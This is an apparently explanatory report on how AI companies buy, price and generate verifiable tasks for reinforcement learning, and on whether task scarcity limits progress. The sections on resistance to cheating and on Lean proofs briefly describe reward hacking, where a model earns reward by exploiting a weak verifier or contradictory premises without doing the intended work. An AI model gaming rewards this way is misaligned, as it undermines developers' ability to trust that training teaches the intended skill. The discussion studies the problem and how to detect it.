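The best-known argument for paying more comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compare the price of a task with the cost of training on it:

- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout
- $7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run
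- $480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

They argue that if an AI company is going to spend $2,400 on computing for each task, it makes little sense to save money by buying $100 tasks, because a bad task would waste the computing as well as the purchase price.

The $15 was the price of output from xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues use a sale price because the same chips could have been serving paying customers. The 500,000 tokens were their forecast for the average rollout on demanding tasks within a year, up from around 100,000 at the time. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, the lifetime cost was $480, so they considered about $500 a sensible minimum price for a task in 2025.

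Some of these inputs look too high. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group of 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes using 16. The smaller group would cut the lifetime cost from $2,400 to $600. The sale price of tokens also includes the seller's profit, and a company might not find enough customers at that price for all the tokens its chips could produce.

Costs from the second half of 2026 are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the research problems in TheoPhysEval cost an average of $2.33 each, which reflects both the price of tokens and the number used. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6 cost $2.6 million. If the run lasted at least the 30 steps shown in Xiaomi's chart, each use of a problem cost at most $55.

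| Basis of the estimate | One rollout | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 rollouts | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 rollouts | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 16 rollouts | $7.50 | $120 | $600 |
| GPT-6 Astra on physics problems, 64 rollouts | $2.33 | $149 | $746 |
| MiMo-V2.6, 16 rollouts | $3.45 at most | $55 at most | $276 at most |

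Each row assumes that a run uses a task only once. Using it five times per run would raise the physics figure from $746 to about $3,700. Long software tasks can use far more tokens than a physics problem. Even at $5 per million tokens, a rollout of 1.5 million tokens would cost $7.50, the same as in the original calculation. The $2,400 figure is therefore plausible for long or heavily reused tasks, but too high for many others.

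The choice between cheap and expensive tasks depends on this figure. Suppose that half of all $200 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of those that cost $2,000, and that the company trains on the bad ones too. Then

cost per sound task = (price + computing) ÷ share of tasks that are sound

| Computing per task | Buying at $200 | Buying at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $276 | $952 | $2,529 |
| $746 | $1,892 | $3,051 |
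| $2,400 | $5,200 | $4,889 |

With these invented success rates, the expensive tasks are the better value only if computing costs more than about $2,050 per task. A company can also avoid much of the waste by testing each task before training. Sixteen trial rollouts at $2.33 each cost about $37 and would identify many tasks that the model always or never solves.

Such a test is less useful for catching a verifier that accepts bad work, because the task's results can look normal. Training on that task wastes computing and also rewards the model for the wrong behaviour. Avoiding these tasks is the better reason to pay for quality, and it applies even when computing is cheap.

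Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected in early 2026 were lower. Comparable prices for the second half of the year do not seem to be public, and suppliers' revenue could have grown just as easily because they sold more tasks as because they charged more. At $90 an hour, $3,000 would pay for about 33 hours of expert time, which is believable for a long software task but not for a typical mathematics problem. The forecast was probably right that prices would rise for the most complex tasks, but too high for the average task.

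### What $1 billion would buy

According to a September 2025 article in The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Dividing $1 billion by the known prices gives the largest number of tasks that amount could buy. The last column uses the same assumptions about contractors' pay as before.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Expert hours per task |
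|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | 1.5 |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | 15 |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 148 |

At any of these prices, the money pays for about 7.4 million hours of work, or 3,700 people working full-time for a year. Finding that many people seems feasible, since Mercor alone already pays 30,000 part-time or occasional contractors.

The real number of tasks would be lower than the 500,000 that the budget could buy at $2,000 each. Some of the money would go on environments and the AI company's own staff. If that takes a fifth of the budget, the rest buys 400,000 tasks. Some of those would be faulty or the wrong difficulty, and if a third fail the company's checks, about 267,000 remain. If the company also wants exclusive rights, at four times the price, it ends up with about 67,000. This last reduction may be too large, because some of the prices that interviewees quoted could already have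 been for exclusive deals.

Even 67,000 tasks would be about three times the upper estimate of 23,000 hard public problems that suit gpt-oss-120b. If each task were used 25 times, the 67,000 would last for about 1,070 training steps of the size Xiaomi used. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the purchase, because more of the tasks would be too easy for a stronger model and many would cover office work instead of mathematics.

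Anthropic's reported $1 billion budget is also small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The $1 billion is about 5% of that. Anthropic is the smaller company, so its budget was probably a larger share of its own computing spending, and the $19 billion covers much more than reinforcement learning. But even if OpenAI had bought everything that Mercor and Surge sold, at a combined pace of about $3 billion a year, the total would have been only about 16% of its projected spending on this computing.

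Leading AI companies could therefore afford to pay considerably more for tasks. If spending on tasks and computing should grow together, as Erdil and colleagues argue, the low ratio might mean that companies are spending too little on tasks or that they can't find enough good ones to buy. Barber and Denain's interviews support the second explanation.

### What money does not quickly buy

One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Another said their company would earn more if it could produce more tasks without lowering quality. A researcher said that people who can supervise the process are also hard to find. A good supervisor needs to know the subject well enough to spot a bad task, and current models well enough to judge which tasks will be hard for them.

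The way suppliers organize the work can make this worse. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer (pseudonym Katya) who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told her which company's model she was helping to train, or what the project was for. The project stopped after her second day, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. What she and the others had learned about writing good tasks was of little use on their next projects. Hers involved judging chatbot conversations.

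Mechanize's founders see this as a reason to employ specialists full-time. They argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) that realistic tasks for long projects require months of continuous attention. They were recruiting engineers for this kind of work, which gave them a commercial reason to say so. The Scale AI researcher interviewed by 钛媒体 says full-time staff are more capable but give a company less capacity and flexibility than a crowd, which can expand quickly but varies in quality.

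Suppliers also have to guess what their customers need. AI companies reveal little about their training, because competitors could learn where a model is weak from a request for specific data. OOAK has started training small models on its own data to see whether their scores improve before it recommends the data to a customer. This can filter out useless data, but a result from a small model may not hold for a much stronger one.

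#### Solving the task again

A blind solve, in which a second expert attempts a task without seeing the answer, can confirm that the task is possible. Blind solves of 500,000 five-hour tasks would take 2.5 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 1,250 people. At $90 an hour, this would add $450 to the cost of each task, which is more than the full price of the cheapest tasks.

If the second expert fails, the supplier has to bring in a third person or throw away what may be one of its best tasks.

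#### Work that a model did

Contractors have an incentive to let a chatbot write their tasks, particularly if they are paid per task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees listed this among the main problems in supervising them. The buyer might pay an expert's price for a task it could have generated itself. A chatbot's mistake in the reference answer would also be especially harmful, because the model in training may well make the same mistake.

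Blind solving offers less protection here than it seems to, because the author and the second solver may both ask similar chatbots and get the same wrong answer. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, but that wouldn't necessarily detect her using a chatbot on her phone. Suppliers can ask for drafts or question contractors about their reasoning, but this again takes time from people who understand the subject.

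#### Resistance to cheating

Interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task properly, as the key sign of quality. A verifier for a spreadsheet task might check only that the final cell contains the right number, so a model could type in the number and skip the calculation. The supplier has to find the loophole, fix the verifier and test it again, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". Interviewees said resistance to reward hacking remained a priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

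Tests with few rollouts can easily miss a rare loophole. If a model exploits one in 1% of its attempts, 64 test rollouts have a 53% chance of containing no example, while 300 have about a 5% chance. Training may involve many more attempts, and once the model finds the loophole, the reward makes the model more likely to use it again. Running 300 test rollouts at $2.33 each would cost about $700, and someone would still have to read enough of the successful ones to recognize the cheating.

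## Making problems without a human author

AI developers can generate learnable problems for a few dollars each or less, and the best generated set improved a strong open model more than the public problems that set was based on. But most methods still start from something people made, such as an old problem, a textbook, a software project or a hand-written program. Errors are also harder to notice, because a model often supplies both the question and the answer.

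### Growing new problems from hard ones

The solution to a problem that a model never solves shows which steps the model is missing. MagicBeanStalk, the method that Lu and colleagues designed, uses such problems as seeds for new ones. Several strong "teacher" models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, first attempt the seed until one of them reaches the known answer. If none does, the method drops the seed. The rest of the process has four steps:

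1. A teacher splits the seed into two or three easier subproblems and splits those again, up to three levels deep. A split survives only if seeing the solved subproblems helps at least one other model with the problem above them.
2. The teacher writes harder versions of the smallest subproblems.
3. Working upwards, the teacher combines these into larger problems, copying the way the original pieces fitted together.
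4. The model that will be trained attempts each finished problem eight times. The problem stays if between one and seven attempts are right and at least one correct attempt finishes within the length limit.

An invented example can start from the AIME problem about sequences. One subproblem is to list the common divisors of 20 and 30, and another is to find a sequence's tenth term from its step. A harder version of the first might use three numbers, 84, 126 and 210, and a harder version of the second might be to find the sum of the first ten terms. Combining them gives a new problem, which is to find every sequence of whole numbers that starts at 7, changes by a fixed step and includes 91, 133 and 217, and then add up the first ten terms of all of them. The step must divide 42, so there are eight sequences, and the answer is 4,880.

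The obvious alternative is to show a teacher model the seed problem and its solution and ask for a variation. Lu and colleagues tried both methods on about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times.

| Result | Direct prompting | MagicBeanStalk |
|---|---|---|
| Problems generated | 2,494 | 3,370 |
| Learnable and solvable within the limit | 31.7% (about 790) | 42.8% (about 1,440) |
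| Seeds that gave at least one such problem | 43.8% | 74.7% |
| Problems rated both new and true to the seed's reasoning | 3.0% | 19.7% |

The ratings in the last row come from GPT-5.6, which gave 300 problems from each method scores out of five. To meet the standard, a problem needed at least four for novelty and at least four for using the same reasoning. About 80% of MagicBeanStalk's problems also missed that standard, so shallow variation is a fair objection to both methods.

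Extra computing alone doesn't explain the difference. On 64 seeds, Lu and colleagues let direct prompting continue until it had used slightly more tokens than MagicBeanStalk. For 13 of the seeds, direct prompting produced a learnable problem that met a looser standard for novelty and reasoning, while MagicBeanStalk did so for 28.

The next table shows how gpt-oss-120b performed after training on different sets of problems. Every training run had a limit of 16K tokens per attempt.

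| Training problems | Eight tests, 16K limit | Eight tests, 32K limit | 47 hard contest problems, 32K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 75.9% | 16.2% |
| All 78,000 public problems | 62.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Best filtered subset of those | 67.0% | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Direct prompting | 66.8% | 75.6% | 20.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.8% | 77.4% | 27.1% |

At the 16K-token limit, training on MagicBeanStalk's problems raised the score by 8.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the filtered subset and 1.1 for the full collection. Much of the 8.6-point gain probably came from the model learning to finish sooner, because the gain shrank to 1.5 points when the limit was 32K. The hard contest problems are better evidence of stronger reasoning, because the gain on them was still 10.9 points at 32K, or about five more problems out of 47.

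The same generated problems raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score from 72.4% to 77.9% at the 16K limit, although Lu and colleagues had selected them to suit gpt-oss-120b. They tested DeepSeek only once on each question, so the size of that gain is less certain.

Wrong answers are a larger risk here than in most human-written sets. Three leading models checked 150 of the mathematics problems and unanimously rejected 8% of the answers. A majority confirmed only 80%, though a model can also fail to confirm a correct answer because the problem is hard. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong, so errors at this rate would probably cancel only a small part of the benefit.

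The yield was much higher in finance. Lu and colleagues started with 340 expert-collected questions about 17 corporate credit agreements and generated about 25,000 candidates from them. About 14,200 were learnable for gpt-oss-120b, or about 42 per original question. The method found new documents similar to the originals and rewrote the questions to fit them, so new material came from the documents as well as the teacher. Training on the learnable problems raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, from 32.4% to 39.3% on one finance test and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another.

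### Variants of problems the model can already solve

Other methods start with easier problems. *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,005 old AIME problems, which raised its score on the 2025 and 2026 exams from 5.6% to 11.5%. Adding 5,000 variants written by GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, raised the score only to about 12%.

They then gave GPT-5-mini specific ways to change a problem's structure, such as reversing the question or moving it to a setting where the same idea works differently. For example, the number 100!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100, ends in 24 zeros in ordinary base 10. A variant could ask about base 12, where the answer is 48 and finding it requires counting factors of 2 and 3. Training on 6,000 such variants brought the score to 14.5%.

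Writing the variants in 20 rounds, each starting from problems the model then solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, brought the score to 16.5%. That worked better than starting from problems it solved less often. All these differences are small. The two papers together have only 60 problems, so two percentage points is little more than one problem.

*SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) turns easy problems about images into harder ones with the same answer. A stronger model receives the image and the original question, but not the answer, and writes a harder question. The model being trained then attempts the new question 16 times. The method keeps the question if at least four attempts reach the original answer and at least two fewer attempts succeed than on the original question.

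This produced 3,380 harder problems from 8,072 originals. On average, the model had solved the chosen originals in about 15 of 16 attempts, but it solved the new versions in only about six. Adding the new problems to the training set improved scores by one or two points on several tests. The check avoids many wrong answers, but it also rejects every new problem that the model can't yet solve.

### A model that sets its own problems

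*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system meant to work without seeds or teachers. One copy of a model writes questions and another tries to solve them. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The question writer earns the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts agree on that answer, which is meant to indicate medium difficulty.

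In the earlier example, three of the eight attempts at the AIME problem ended in 178 and two in 94, so R-Zero would have correctly chosen 178 as the key. If two more attempts had ended in 94, R-Zero would have chosen 94 instead, and training would have reinforced the error.

The gains did not last in the longest experiment so far. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

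Faulty questions were part of the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the questions valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. A question with a missing condition tends to get differing answers from the solver, which makes it look like a good question of medium difficulty. R-Zero's filter for medium difficulty therefore raised the share of faulty questions, leaving only 27.6% valid. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 faulty questions in a set of 1,273. Training on the repaired set gave a score of 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for the original.

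The questions also became repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it compares wording, and it sorted the most common type into 22 separate groups. By round ten, the solver's most common answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions.

Li and colleagues' improved version, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject faulty questions and compares each new question with eight others. If a share p of the others are of the same type, the question's chance of passing is about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. The best score in the first five rounds was 51.6%, and the score after ten rounds was 51.9%, so the later rounds mainly preserved the gain. At the start, R-Quest needs GPT-5.6 Sol to label the examples that teach the solver to recognize a faulty question.

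Some evidence from problems about images is more encouraging. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model's average accuracy was still rising after five rounds of training on problems it had generated without outside data. The R-Zero test was twice as long, so a later decline remains possible. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, which shows the question writer a few human examples and mixes human problems into the training.

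AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to determine who won each game, but R-Zero relies only on the model's own vote to decide which answers are correct, and that vote becomes less reliable as the model gets worse.

### Checking an integral by differentiating it

Some areas of mathematics have a check almost as dependable as the rules of Go. Finding an integral can be hard, but differentiating the answer is routine. Someone who starts with the function F(x) = −sin(ln x)/x can differentiate it to get

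f(x) = (sin(ln x) − cos(ln x)) ÷ x²

and then ask for the integral of f. A program can check any proposed answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with f.

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a small model to write such problems together with their answers. The reward for the writer is

reward = V × (1 − solver's pass rate)

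where V is 1 if the answer differentiates correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the solver succeeds in three of ten attempts, a valid problem earns 0.7. A faulty one earns nothing, however often the solver fails, so the writer can't profit from impossible questions.

The share of the writer's problems that came with a correct answer rose from 30.6% at the start of training to 75.5% after 200 steps, and the solver's pass rate on the valid problems fell from 36% to 18%. The next table shows the solver's score on a set of competition integrals after each round of training. Ordinary training without generated problems reached 38.8%.

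| Round | Checked by differentiation | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 45.4% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 49.7% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 51.0% | 30.5% |

A reliable check prevented scores from declining, but the gains still shrank. Across all integral tests, the three rounds added 20.0, 2.9 and 0.8 points, while training time rose from 63 to 116 hours on eight chips. Some of the added difficulty was probably just length, since the average valid expression grew from 24 elements to 44.

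The problems were also hard for Qwen models up to eight times the size of the model that wrote them. So with this kind of check, a weaker model can write useful problems for a stronger one.

The same approach helped much less in general mathematics, where Lai and colleagues had to use other language models as judges. The average score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, but ordinary training on existing problems reached 67.6%. Few subjects have a check as simple as differentiation. Factoring is one, because a program can multiply two large primes to make a problem and then check the answer against them, but most olympiad problems have no check that simple.

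### Puzzle generators

A puzzle generator is a program that fills in a template and works out the answer itself. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators, each with a verifier and adjustable difficulty, in areas such as algebra, geometry, logic and games. *TRON* (2026) describes 520 more for puzzles about images.

The AIME sequence problem would make a simple generator. The program picks a starting number s and two later terms, then finds every whole number that divides both distances from s. If there are k such divisors and they add up to σ, the answer is

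k × s + 9 × σ

For the original problem, this gives 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178. If the sequences start at 5 and include 29 and 41, it gives 6 × 5 + 9 × 28 = 282. The program can produce endless problems at almost no cost, and every answer is correct as long as the program is correct.

However, a model that has learned the formula can solve them all. Larger numbers make the arithmetic longer without requiring a new idea, so the number of generators is a better measure of variety than the number of puzzles. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Golden Goose* that it is hard to go beyond a few hundred generators because a person normally has to design each one. They were promoting an alternative, and *TRON* already has 520, a little above their limit. Coding models could presumably write many more, but someone would still have to think of types of puzzle that teach different skills.

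The benefits may also vary by subject. When *Golden Goose* continued training a small model on a set of generators called RLVE, the model improved a lot in mathematics but less in science and programming. *Reasoning Core* (2026) evaluates a broader range of generators, but it trains models to imitate written solutions, so its results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Proofs that Lean can check

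With the proof checker Lean, a proof problem doesn't need an answer key. Once someone has written a theorem in Lean's language, a model can be rewarded for a proof that nobody has seen before. The model can also try to disprove the statement, so even a false conjecture can be useful for training. Lean could therefore recover many of the proof problems that DeepSeek and Albalak et al. discarded.

Translating a problem into Lean moves the risk of error from the answer to the statement. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 returns the original number. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A careless translation that uses natural numbers makes this true statement false, because starting at 0 gives 1.

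A mistake can also make a theorem too easy. Suppose a translated problem assumes that x is greater than 3 and x² is less than 4. No number meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, including 1 = 2. The model would then earn its reward for finding the contradiction instead of doing the intended mathematics. A person or another model therefore has to compare each formal statement with what the author meant.

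Problems that ask for a number need an extra step. The Lean version of the AIME problem would state that the total is 178, so whoever writes it must already know the answer. The model could instead propose the number and prove that it is correct, but the rules would have to exclude answers that only restate the question.

Someone also has to choose statements worth proving. A program could list true facts such as 1,234 + 4,321 = 5,555 forever, but few would teach a model anything. NuminaMath-LEAN avoids this problem by using existing competition questions, so it adds few new ones. Lean lets programs check many more problems but does less to supply ideas for good ones.

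### Tasks from ordinary text

Textbooks and forums contain a great deal of reasoning that no simple program can grade. *Golden Goose*, by Lu, Acuna and colleagues, turns this material into multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 removes a few important steps from a passage and writes plausible but wrong alternatives. The model in training has to choose the missing text, and the verifier only has to check whether it chose correctly.

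One example explains why ammonia turns copper sulphate solution dark blue. The missing step is the reaction of ammonia with water, and the wrong options contain similar equations with different products. The method also works on written proofs, though recognizing a missing step is easier than writing the proof.

The result was more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. About 70% of them were learnable for a small model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, compared with 25% of the 136,000 problems it had trained on before.

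The 70% figure probably overstates the tasks' value, because they are multiple choice. The mathematics questions had nine options, so a model guessing at random would get a mixture of right and wrong answers in about 85% of groups of 16 attempts. A task can therefore look learnable when the model is only guessing. An option marked wrong might also be correct, and GPT-5 wrote all the options for the main set with no separate check.

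The tasks still have some value for training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped improving after about 300 steps on ordinary problems, and further training on them lowered its average score by 0.8 points. Adding the new tasks raised the score by 2.3 points. In cybersecurity, where there was no public training set of this kind, 100 steps of training on tasks made from web pages raised the average score on three tests by 4.4 points.

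The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. In the MagicBeanStalk comparison, training on the published *Golden Goose* tasks raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 1.9 points. The comparison was a little unfair because nobody had selected the tasks to suit that model.

### Tasks from software projects

Xiaomi turned recorded fixes from public software projects into tasks for *MiMo-V2.6*. If the project's description of a bug had too little detail, Xiaomi had a language model write a new description from the fix and instructed it not to reveal the solution.

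Some tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new code, to show that the fix works. Others must pass on both, to show that the fix broke nothing else. Xiaomi ran the tests eight times to catch any with unstable results. It also had an AI agent attempt each task four times and a second agent compare each attempt with the requirements. If the second agent rated a solution correct but it failed the tests, or the reverse, Xiaomi marked the task for review.

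For other tasks, which did not need a recorded fix, agents picked a working feature in a project, described what it should do and built the task around it.

Xiaomi built its cybersecurity problems from OSS-Fuzz, a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. In each problem, the model must find an input that crashes a program by triggering one particular bug. The verifier checks that the crash has the right type and location, since a complex program may crash for dozens of other reasons. Both the problems and the information needed to check answers come from people's earlier work finding and confirming bugs.

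Xiaomi also used requests from its employees and tasks from commercial suppliers. This fits the Mechanize founders' argument that automatic methods don't yet replace handmade tasks, though Xiaomi doesn't say how many tasks came from each source.

Small sets of generated software tasks can also help. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 command-line tasks and produced 100 new ones. Its software measured how often the model solved each original task, then prompted for a harder, easier or different version. Training raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 40.0% to 49.2% on one test and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. Simpler ways of generating tasks reached at most 46.8% and 27.3%, so most of the gain came from having new tasks at all.

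Each new task came with a solution that had to pass its tests. This shows that the task is possible, but the same model wrote the instructions, the solution and the tests. If it misunderstood something, all three could contain the same mistake.

### How far the human material stretches

The next table compares the number of starting problems with the number of new ones. The first two rows count only learnable problems.

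| Method | Starting problems | New problems | New per starting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicBeanStalk, mathematics | 1,250 | 1,440 | 1.2 |
| MagicBeanStalk, finance | 340, plus new documents | 14,200 | 42 |
| *Question Begets Question*, structural changes | 1,005 | 6,000 | 6 |
| *SynthRL* | 8,072 | 3,380 | 0.4 |
| *Envs-FORGE* | 100 | 100 | 1 |

These ratios are not upper limits, because researchers often stopped once they had enough. *Envs-FORGE*, for example, had a target of exactly 100 tasks. The same seeds should yield more problems for a while, but the new ones would probably become more repetitive.

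The other methods need different kinds of human input. The integral writer started with a small number of textbook problems and relied on existing algebra software. Each puzzle generator needs a designer. *Golden Goose* needs large amounts of text but no new writing. R-Zero needs no written problems, which may be one reason its questions got worse.

MagicBeanStalk's yield gives a rough idea of how much generation could add to the public supply. In the 78,000-problem collection, gpt-oss-120b never solved about 4,900 problems. Used as seeds, at 1.15 new problems each, these would produce about 5,700 problems, in addition to the 9,500 that were already learnable. If a developer used each new problem 25 times, the 5,700 would last about 90 training steps of the size that Xiaomi used. The real yield could be lower, because the model failed to solve the 4,900 even with twice the length limit used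 in the MagicBeanStalk test.

Generating a problem costs far less than the $200 to $2,000 that companies pay for a task. In the comparison on 64 seeds, MagicBeanStalk used about 510,000 tokens for each seed that produced a suitable problem, or about $8 at the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed. The *Envs-FORGE* tasks took fewer than 30,000 tokens each, or less than 50 cents at the same price. Neither figure includes all the attempts needed to measure difficulty, but even several times the cost would be far below an expert's fee.

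The most serious remaining objection is that many of these methods depend on a stronger model. If GPT-5-mini writes problems for a much weaker model, the weaker model's gains may come from knowledge already in GPT-5-mini. A company training the strongest model has no stronger model to use in this way.

The models that help make problems may not need to be stronger than the model being trained. DeepSeek v4 Flash improved after training on MagicBeanStalk's problems, even though it already scored slightly higher on the eight tests than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the teachers, when both were limited to 16K tokens. The model that wrote the integral problems was no larger than the model it helped to train. A company could also let its best model work on a seed for much longer than training allows, then use the solution to build problems that the same model can attempt within the normal limit. The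 company would still need a person or a reliable checker such as Lean for seeds that the model can't solve however long it works.

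## Arguments for and against a near-term ceiling

The people who warn most clearly about a shortage of training tasks say it would make progress slower and more expensive, but they don't predict that progress will stop. In mathematics, AI now looks very unlikely to stall at the level of problems people can already solve, because it solved several famous open problems in 2026. It is much less certain that practice on checkable problems improves work that no program can check.

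### Three things a ceiling could mean

A "ceiling" could mean that scores on exam-style problems stop rising, that extra computing for RLVR stops improving models, or that AI's general ability stalls. People often argue for one of these with evidence about another. The table gives a test for each over the next one to two years, up to the end of 2028. After that, new training methods could change the question.

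| Claim | What would show it by the end of 2028 | What could look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores stop rising | Models stay well short of full marks on new tests with correct answer keys | Old tests on which models already score close to 100% |
| Extra RLVR computing goes to waste | Much larger training runs barely beat smaller ones | Faulty tasks or a poor training method |
| General ability stalls | New models can do little that the models of 2026 could not | Employers that are slow to use what models can do |

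Scores on some tests have almost stopped rising because few problems are left to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, which leaves one unsolved problem. Such a plateau is a misleading sign of a near-term ceiling, and slow adoption can be just as misleading. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes companies where teams of two or three people get far more done with AI while the company as a whole struggles to benefit.

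General ability could also keep rising even if RLVR stopped helping. Kourabi and Patel credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger-scale pretraining.

### The case for a ceiling

Barber and Denain warn of a bottleneck, but they say the extra computing risks going to waste only if companies lack varied, well-made tasks. They also cite the AI researcher Kevin Lu, who argues that scaling up training environments is a key challenge for continued progress.

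Pretraining could use text that people had already put on the internet for their own purposes, but people rarely write a verifier unless they need one. Kourabi and Patel point out that reinforcement learning has no comparable collection of tasks, so someone has to build most of them from scratch.

A researcher's blog post, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, contends that tasks for training AI agents are in short supply. Tests for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. The post argues that nobody can label thousands more by hand in every field, and asks whether software could generate them instead.

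Lu and colleagues argue that the shortage gets worse as models improve, and that "scaling RLVR increasingly becomes a data problem". As a model gets stronger, more of the existing problems become too easy for it, and fewer people can write the harder ones it needs. Their finding that gpt-oss-120b could learn from only about 12% of a large collection supports this, at least for public mathematics problems.

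All of this is good evidence that tasks are a constraint, but not that more computing has stopped improving models. In a January 2026 article that describes how laborious the tasks are to make, Kourabi and Patel also wrote that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute".

The philosopher Toby Ord argues more directly that extra training gives poor returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and disputes it. Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, which show the model's AIME score rising as it uses more computing on each problem and as it gets more reinforcement learning.

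- 100 times more thinking: from about 20% to about 80%
- 100 times more training: from about 33% to about 66%

Ord takes the second slope to be half the first, so training would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more computing to match the 60-point rise. With the rounded scores used directly, training adds 33 points per hundredfold increase, so 60 points would take about 1.8 such increases, or roughly 4,300 times more computing. This small difference in reading the chart more than halves the estimate.

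Epoch AI replies that the charts contain few points and have no numbers on the computing axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the cost of training. Better methods and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then, but the reply gives no comparable measurement for a recent leading model, so nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Ord's figures also concern mathematics in 2024, while much of the later effort went into extending reinforcement learning to other subjects.

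### The case against a ceiling

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that AI companies can get more tasks by spending more. He estimated that a company might reasonably spend 5% of its budget on tasks, which could easily reach $1 billion for the largest companies. That would buy 10 million tasks at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000.

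These are upper limits. The earlier estimate for the same budget was as low as 67,000 after allowing for faulty tasks and exclusive contracts. Tasks also have to differ from one another. OpenAI could generate unlimited primary-school arithmetic problems, but more of them would teach its models nothing. The number of distinct tasks matters more than the total, and companies don't publish either.

Greenblatt was mainly arguing against people who expected a sudden jump in ability once companies got good tasks. He thinks better tasks already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that companies will need to keep improving them just to stay on the same trend. This is a reason to doubt both a jump and an abrupt stop. It also means progress could slow if tasks stopped improving, and he accepts that advances "could just randomly peter out".

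He put the computing needed to train on one hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because a company would want about 100 training steps with around 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts costing $1,000 to $10,000. But the objection seems to assume that every rollout is for the same task. Training runs normally spread each step over many tasks, so the cost per task is much lower unless the company reuses the same tasks heavily. If the commenter were right, computing would cost even more compared with the tasks, and companies could justify paying more for good tasks.

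Suppliers are responding to demand. Scale AI says that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve reinforcement learning environments. The company is advertising its services and does not give a number of tasks, but its claim fits with the fast growth of other sellers.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, show that people can write tasks by the thousand in at least one field. They work at Surge AI, which sells such tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks, of which 1,000 required a change to a real software project and 700 required work at the command line. They used each task about once, with eight rollouts per task.

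| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

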